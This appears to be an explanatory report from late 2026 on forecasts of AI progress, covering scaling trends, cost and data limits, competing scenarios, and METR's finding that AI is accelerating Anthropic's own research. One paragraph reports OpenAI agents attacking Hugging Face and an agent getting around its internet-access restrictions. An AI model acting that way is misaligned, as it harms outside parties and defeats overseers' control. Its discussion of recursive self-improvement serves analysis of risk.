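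The pioneers had a weaker basis for their forecasts than people have now, because they didn't have years of measurements from a series of increasingly capable systems. They had seen programs solve small, tidy problems and assumed that programs would solve larger ones too. Lighthill's main complaint was that the number of possibilities to search exploded as problems grew. The pioneers' mistake is therefore a better argument against extrapolating from an impressive demonstration than against extrapolating from a measured trend. But it shows that experts can be wrong by decades about the progress of a technology they are building.

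More recently, careful forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on a newer panel was substantially underestimating progress.

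The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred over the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its writers, graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable quantities ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. This error is much smaller than the tournament's, even though many people thought the scenario absurd.

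These mistakes have a rough pattern. The forecasts that were too low mostly concerned tests with clear answers, while those that were too high often concerned changes in the world, such as driverless taxis everywhere or hospitals without radiologists. Correcting for this record would mean expecting benchmark results earlier than the typical panel does, and effects on ordinary work later than enthusiasts do. The sample is small, and the pattern could change, particularly if AI starts to speed up its own deployment.

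### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts of when AI will match people in all areas, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), still differ by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, using language models to draft most of the text and people to check it. In the largest survey they cite, AI researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. A similar survey just a year earlier gave 2060.

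The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition under which AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and its dates in the table assume that it does. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, has separate questions for a "weakly general" system and a full one. The writer Benjamin Todd made his estimate in spring 2026 (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). OpenAI's date is a target for its own research.

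| Who | When | What they expect | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
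| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Todd | Spring 2026 | Something like AGI, if trends merely continue | 2029–2030 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |

Differing definitions explain much of the spread in forecasts. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected full automation of labour to come 69 years after machines could do every task better than people, although such machines could presumably do every job. Part of that gap may be an allowance for slow adoption, but Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also found that people with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

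Nobody can yet say which of these groups to trust, because too few long-range AI forecasts have reached the dates they were made for. The groups also have different incentives, since OpenAI benefits when investors believe its target and a panellist loses nothing by being wrong about 2050.

The direction in which forecasts have changed is more informative than any single date. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved to earlier dates. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already include any change they expect. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters have been adjusting too slowly, though they may also be copying one another.

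Every forecast in the table predates the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November. The proof is a good reason to expect automated mathematics, and perhaps some kinds of automated AI research, sooner. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will meet the demanding definitions, because they include much work that no proof checker can verify.

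## What has driven the gains, and could it run out?

A trend is better evidence when people know its causes and can check whether they are still operating. People can partly do this for AI. Sarma and colleagues consider computing power and investment useful for predicting progress. Developers have improved their models by using more computing power for training, finding more efficient algorithms, training on tasks that a program can grade, letting models compute for longer when people use them, and collecting more data. These causes have different limits, so one can run out while others continue.

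### Computing power for training

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its predictions, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. With more computing power, a developer can train a larger model on more data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months.

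Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) calculate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that growth at this rate until 2030 would multiply the figure by roughly 3,000. They say in their summary that a 125-fold increase is possible by then without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. That equals only three years of growth at the present rate.

We can split the fivefold growth into parts to see how long it could last. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, as Epoch AI found. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Together these explain growth of 3.5 times a year. Most of the remaining factor of 1.4 probably comes from the largest training runs taking a growing share of the world's chips:

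5 ≈ 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.4 (larger share) × 2.5 (more and better chips).

The first two factors can't last. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months doesn't make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. A developer's share of the world's chips can't grow indefinitely either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world builds chips. Training compute would then grow 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months instead of every five.

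This split is rough. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, while the figures above work out to about a fifth. Developers could also make up for the nine-month limit by building data centres faster or by spreading one training run across several of them.

### Why a steady gain needs a multiplying input

Researchers have found that a model's performance improves by a predictable amount each time its developer multiplies the computing power by ten. They call such regularities *scaling laws*, and many of them are power laws. Suppose a model's error rate follows

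error = 40% × *C*^(−0.1),

where *C* is the computing power compared with today's. Doubling *C* multiplies the error rate by 2^(−0.1), or 0.93, so halving the error rate takes ten doublings.

| Computing power | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 32 | 28% |
| 1,024 | 20% |
| 1,048,576 | 10% |

Going from 40% to 20% takes 1,024 times as much computing power, and going from 20% to 10% takes another 1,024 times as much. If computing power grows fivefold a year, each halving takes 4.3 years. If it grows 2.5 times a year, each takes 7.6 years. At today's prices, the cost rises by the same factor as the computing power. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the first halving would require a run costing $512 billion.

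OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for the older GPT-4o, Brookings reported. Bengio and colleagues describe this improvement as consistent with scaling laws, but OpenAI still discontinued the model. The gains were apparently too small to justify its cost.

A modest fall in the error rate can let a model finish much longer tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of ruining its work at each step will finish a 69-step task half the time. If the chance falls to 0.5%, it will finish a 138-step task just as often. So returns can diminish on a test of single answers without diminishing in the length of task a model can do. Scaling laws have held while model size grew a millionfold, but they are patterns in past results and may not hold for much larger models.

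### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year, though the rate could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Ho and colleagues' estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of benchmarks.

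Efficiency multiplies the effect of computing power, so fivefold annual growth in computing power and threefold annual growth in efficiency together give a 15-fold increase each year. If computing power grew only 2.5-fold a year, the combined increase would be 7.5-fold. Under a power law, the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the combined increase, so progress would continue at about three-quarters of its old pace (log 7.5 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.74). If time horizons followed the same rule, they would double every 5.4 months instead of every four.

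That is a noticeable slowdown but nowhere near a halt. The calculation may be too optimistic, though, because it assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on computing. A shortage of chips could therefore slow both the growth in computing power and the gains in efficiency, unless AI takes over enough of the research to make up for it.

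### Ord's case for a slowdown

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on two newer methods: reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and letting a model reason longer before it answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that both are becoming expensive ways to make progress. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it.

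Ord started from two charts of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation per question raised the model's score from around 20% to around 80%. Doing 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to around 66%. The second improvement is about half as large, so Ord estimated that a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much computation per question.

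Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because developers spent so little on it. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase raises the whole budget by only 9%, but once it takes up half, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. Longer reasoning then becomes the cheaper way to improve a model, but the developer pays for it every time somebody uses the model, whereas it pays for training once and can spread the cost over all users.

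In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also thought METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because developers were spending more on each attempt, which METR's measure largely doesn't account for. A rising time horizon alone therefore wouldn't refute his forecast, and testing it would also require looking at what the models cost to run.

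Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI's charts contained few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. In another study, one reinforcement-learning algorithm improved more than twice as steeply as another, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget.

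Epoch AI's other reply is that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. More generally, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

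*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same range, though it relied partly on Epoch AI's data. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall in price over a year. Prices for real work may be falling more slowly. This is because developers train small, cheap models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI acknowledges that these models tend to score higher on benchmarks than their general ability warrants.

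Falling prices are only a partial answer to Ord, because they quickly make last year's abilities cheap, while his forecast is about new abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more costly models. If the price of computation falls tenfold and next year's hardest tasks need ten times as much computation as this year's, they will cost the same. If they need 100 times as much, they will cost ten times more, and fewer people will pay for them. Epoch AI makes a good case that high costs are temporary for each ability, but progress at the frontier could still slow.

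Developers also can't rely on longer reasoning alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation when the model is used. Larger models also gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, so the best results still require both large models and long reasoning.

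### Data

Developers have multiplied their training data by about 2.5 each year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet contains around 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and some training sets are already close to that size. At this rate, a developer that used half of the available text would need all of it nine months later.

Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as text, but a frame of video usually carries less meaning than a paragraph, and researchers need better ways to train models on it. Developers can also use models to generate new training data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers. In creative writing or strategic planning, mistakes can build up from one generation of models to the next.

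A shortage of text would therefore affect some abilities much more than others. Models could keep getting better at proofs and code while their judgement hardly improved, making their abilities even more uneven.

### Electricity, chips and money

AI uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts each. They think planned construction in the United States could probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts, so electricity would become a serious obstacle only in the upper part of that range.

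Such runs would need enormous data centres. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of the largest, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. A 16-gigawatt run would need the equivalent of 15 such sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Chip factories take three to five years to build, so manufacturers can't respond quickly when demand jumps. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, because a chip must repeatedly read the model's numbers from memory as the model writes. Memory therefore limits how many agents can run at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running frontier models.

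The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

Money may run short sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has been quadrupling each year. At that rate, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion in two years. Worldwide capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

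Revenue from customers funds part of this investment. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. But in June Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of 2026, five of the largest cloud companies would together be spending more on equipment than their operations brought in. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or find new investors, so further growth would depend more on what lenders and investors believe AI will earn.

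Developers have also paused some of their own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Even so, by mid-November Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. When abilities double every four months, a two-week pause holds progress back by about an eighth of a doubling, so only much longer pauses, or pauses by several developers at once, would change the trend much.

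### Is the method itself the limit?

Yann LeCun's objection would apply even if developers had unlimited chips and money. In a 2023 paper that Brookings cites, he and Jacob Browning argued that a system trained only on language will "never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. People learn much of what they know by seeing and handling things, and rarely write it down because everyone already knows it. LeCun wants machines to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to predict the results of their actions and make plans.

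He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because they produce one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of being a mistake that the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of being right. With *e* at 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't have to hold for models, which can notice a mistake and go back. An agent can also run its code to see whether it works. Claude and Alpöge could not have produced 17 million lines of valid proof if they had been unable to recover from early mistakes. Lean caught those mistakes, so the argument remains stronger for work that has no reliable way to catch them.

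LeCun's point about learning from the world is harder to dismiss, and no AI system can yet cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. But frontier models increasingly learn from more than language. Developers already train them on images, and reinforcement learning lets them act and learn from the result. Brookings notes that the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton also expect progress to come from data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message does a narrow version of this. So LeCun could be right about the limits of text while developers gradually adopt what he says is missing.

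Many researchers share his doubts. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The association's report lists weaknesses in areas including long-term planning, memory, causal reasoning and continual learning after training.

This is good evidence against the view that bigger models are enough. It is much weaker evidence about risk, because developers don't rely on scaling alone. Someone might give scaling alone a 15% chance of producing general intelligence within some period and, if it fails, give new methods a 30% chance. The overall chance is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30, or about 40%, so that person would agree with the 76% and still have plenty of reason to worry.

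The survey question was also about general intelligence, which many kinds of harm don't require. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in software could help someone attack a hospital's computers even if it could never learn many other skills. Brookings cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that general intelligence requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences. Even if she is right, an AI system can cause damage without being sentient.

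### Four scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four ways these causes could play out. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and Bengio and colleagues included the four scenarios in the safety report.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens to the causes | Precedent |
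|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Larger training runs and longer reasoning stop paying off, computing power or money runs short, or no major new algorithms appear | Airliner speed after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own mistakes | Scaling and new algorithms bring smaller gains, reasoning carries over poorly to new subjects, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
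| Progress continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only general direction | Computing power and data keep growing without serious limits, and developers find ways for models to learn on the job | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, but mostly lags behind them at physical work | Scaling continues or speeds up, researchers make major breakthroughs, and AI contributes more to its own development | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

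Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and found little agreement among experts about which is most likely. The first, in which the gains end after 2025, already looks less likely than it did in February. In November 2026, Epoch AI's index was still rising by 14 points a year, and the best models had passed 12 hours on METR's software tasks, at least at a 50% success rate. Progress could still stall in 2027, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

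If training runs stopped getting longer and stopped taking a larger share of the world's chips, and nothing else changed, progress would continue, though perhaps somewhat more slowly. It would probably stall only if several of the causes behind it failed together. A collapse in investment could do that, because the same money pays for chips, electricity and the experiments behind new algorithms. Even then, existing models would remain, and people could keep finding cheaper ways to run them.

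## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI models now do part of AI research. They write code, run experiments and analyse results for the researchers who build their successors, while people still buy the chips, raise the money and look for better algorithms. If better models make this research faster, each advance will help produce the next, and forecasts that extend the past trend will be too low, because most of that trend comes from years when AI contributed little to AI research.

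Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. In a weak form, a model saves its developers an hour a day, while in the strongest form, a model would design and train its successor without help. How much forecasts should change depends on how much AI speeds up its own development.

### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose capability doubles in *T* months, and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

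*T* + *Tq* + *Tq*² + … + *Tq*^(*n*−1) = *T* × (1 − *q*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

The table shows the total time in months when the first doubling takes four months.

| Doublings | Growth in capability | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 9.8 | 12 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 13.4 | 20 | 29.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 17.9 | 40 | 104 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 19.8 | 80 | 747 |

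With *q* above 1, progress slows. With *q* at 0.8, the total time never passes 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means capability becomes infinite after 20 months.

No real process follows the formula that far. The tenth doubling would take 16 days and the twentieth less than two, but a large training run takes months and building a chip factory takes years. Delays like these would push *q* back up long before the limit. The early doublings can still matter, because a 32-fold gain in 13 months instead of 20 leaves much less time to prepare.

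When AI doubles in capability, it lets researchers do *h* times as much useful research each month. But they have already made the easiest improvements, so the next doubling needs *d* times as much research as the last. The next doubling therefore takes *q* = *d* ÷ *h* times as long. If it needs 1.5 times as much research and researchers become only 1.2 times as productive, *q* is 1.25 and progress slows. If they become 1.9 times as productive, *q* is about 0.8 and progress speeds up.

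Economists describe the rise in *d* as ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI developers have compensated for the same difficulty by hiring people and buying chips. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, before AI gave much help, this hiring and buying grew roughly fast enough to keep the pace of progress steady.

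A single speed-up doesn't show that *q* is below 1. If a new tool doubles the pace of research but never improves after that, the doubling time falls from four months to two and stays there, or lengthens again as ideas get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, the tool has to keep improving fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### What METR found at Anthropic

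The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff members.

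The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

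Three unreleased models strongly influenced the result. They finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

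In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) gives the recent slope on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so the earlier slope, half as steep, was about 15. By the rule of thumb that five points double the 80% time horizon, the horizon would grow about 8-fold in a year at the earlier slope and about 56-fold at the recent one. The rule applies to Epoch's scale, which may not match Anthropic's exactly, and the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than either figure. Still, doubling the slope on an index like this greatly changes what the trend predicts.

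### Why METR thinks AI is the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think these factors could explain why it had lasted, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the overall pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

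Part of the evidence is that the speed-up began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. This timing is weak evidence, because developers change many things in the same few months, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% figure describes what sustained the faster pace a year later.

Most of the help came from people using Claude as an assistant. Rodriguez reports that one researcher told METR his colleagues had found very promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. METR saw only early signs of Claude making important contributions without human direction. Anthropic said that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research work in August, under human supervision, after leading almost none in February.

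METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant bottleneck and concluded that there was a serious risk of still faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, so it wasn't confident in this finding.

### How far to trust a redacted report

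Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR said much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up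 the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Readers therefore have to consider whether METR had reason to exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome news that its research was accelerating. But the finding also suggested that Anthropic had reached a threshold at which it had promised stronger safeguards. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, Mowshowitz notes, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed.

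### One jump or a steeper climb?

Toby Ord has proposed another explanation for the test scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A line fitted to data that include such a jump will be steeper than the underlying trend. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before after allowing for the jump.

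Dprkay redrew the graph in several ways and reached a similar conclusion. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The analysis is informal and uses a few models, and Claude drew the graphs. Both estimates are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the objection is only to the size of the speed-up.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were the main part of the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR may be right, but outsiders can't check that evidence, so they have good reason to give the published data more weight than METR did.

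METR varied the statistical methods and benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version still gave a figure of about two. But these checks can't correct a problem that all the versions share. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Its speed-up also looks smaller when its scores are compared with those of other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that it might have tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

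Catching up can explain only a temporary speed-up, and Anthropic has little left to catch up on. By September, its best public model was two points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, and the internal scores it shared with METR covered unreleased models that were better than any public model. If Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year, catching up can't be the reason.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the result may not extend to messy work. This would fit METR's separate finding in November that progress was uneven and models still did worse on tasks that call for judgement. The index can also understate progress. METR noted that mathematics scores had not accelerated much in a year when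 AI was helping to solve famous open problems, presumably because the tests have no questions hard enough to show the improvement.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. She divides progress into growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms. METR found that growth in compute had not accelerated, so faster improvement in algorithms must account for the whole speed-up.

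If compute used to provide a fraction *f* of progress, then for the overall pace to double, algorithms have to improve

(2 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

times as fast as before. With *f* at one half, that is 3 times. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because neither the size of the speed-up nor AI's share of it is certain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a formula economists call Cobb–Douglas:

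pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power for experiments keeps growing at its previous rate, researchers have to become 4 times as productive for algorithms to improve twice as fast, and 9 times as productive for three times as fast. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find more quickly, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive.

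This number depends heavily on METR's estimate. If *f* is one half and the true speed-up is 1.3, algorithms are improving 1.6 times as fast as before, and researchers need to be only about 2.6 times as productive. If the speed-up is 3, they need to be 25 times as productive. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, but a researcher who needs the result of a training run has to wait for it to finish, however productive they are.

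Anthropic's staff gave a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Taken literally, the answer means that eight hours of work now takes 40 minutes, including meetings and checking Claude's output. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower.

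Estimates based on code output are lower. Anthropic said that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That is doubtful, since AI can easily produce long-winded code, and Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose far less than coding activity. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

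### Is the feedback strong enough to run away?

AI could double the pace of progress without setting off runaway acceleration. In September, before METR's assessment, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the feedback from AI into its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose growth in staff and computing power produces 10 points of progress in a year, and each point of progress helps researchers produce another *s* points. The first 10 points lead to 10*s* more, those lead to 10*s*² more, and so on. When *s* is below 1, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − *s*).

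| Strength of the feedback (*s*) | Points of progress | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.11 times |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 1.67 times |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | runaway |

If Naam's estimate is about this kind of strength, *s* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. METR's central estimate implies stronger feedback, with an overall pace of 2, compared with 1.2 without AI. That is a speed-up of 1.67 times, so *s* is about 0.4. This is two to four times Naam's estimate, but the feedback would still have to become 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself.

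The two estimates agree at the low end of METR's range. If the overall speed-up is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of it, *s* is about 0.18. But this calculation assumes every round of feedback has already happened. AI has been a big help to researchers for only about a year, so some rounds are probably still to come. If only the first round has happened, METR's central estimate implies an *s* of 0.67, which is much closer to the point of runaway.

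This strength, *s*, can also change. It should rise as models take over more of the work, because each improvement in them then helps more. Requiring a person to approve every experiment limits how much a better model can help, so removing that requirement could suddenly strengthen the feedback. Naam expects the returns to fall instead. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. If so, developers could rely on AI for most of their research without making progress any faster than before.

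That is a good argument against treating heavy use of AI as proof of acceleration. A developer might report that AI writes nearly all its code and still be progressing at its old pace. METR's finding is harder to dismiss this way because METR measured the result of the research, which is how fast the models improved. Naam had also written that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but he didn't have the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, called for better data and admitted that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

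### Do other developers show the same acceleration?

METR studied only Anthropic, where it measured a 90% increase. OpenAI's figures from the same month, 16.4 points a year on its internal index against 14 on Epoch's, suggest an increase of only 17%, if the two scales are comparable.

OpenAI's researchers also depend heavily on AI. Between March and October, their agents became much better at tasks that take several hours. Either that improvement had not yet had much effect on the pace of research, or Anthropic's speed-up came partly from causes that didn't apply at OpenAI. A 17% increase is close to what Naam's estimate of the feedback would predict, but it's also small enough to come from differences between the two indexes.

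Revenue creates a second kind of feedback, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth rose partly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total, which can happen even when neither company's growth speeds up.

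### How forecasts changed

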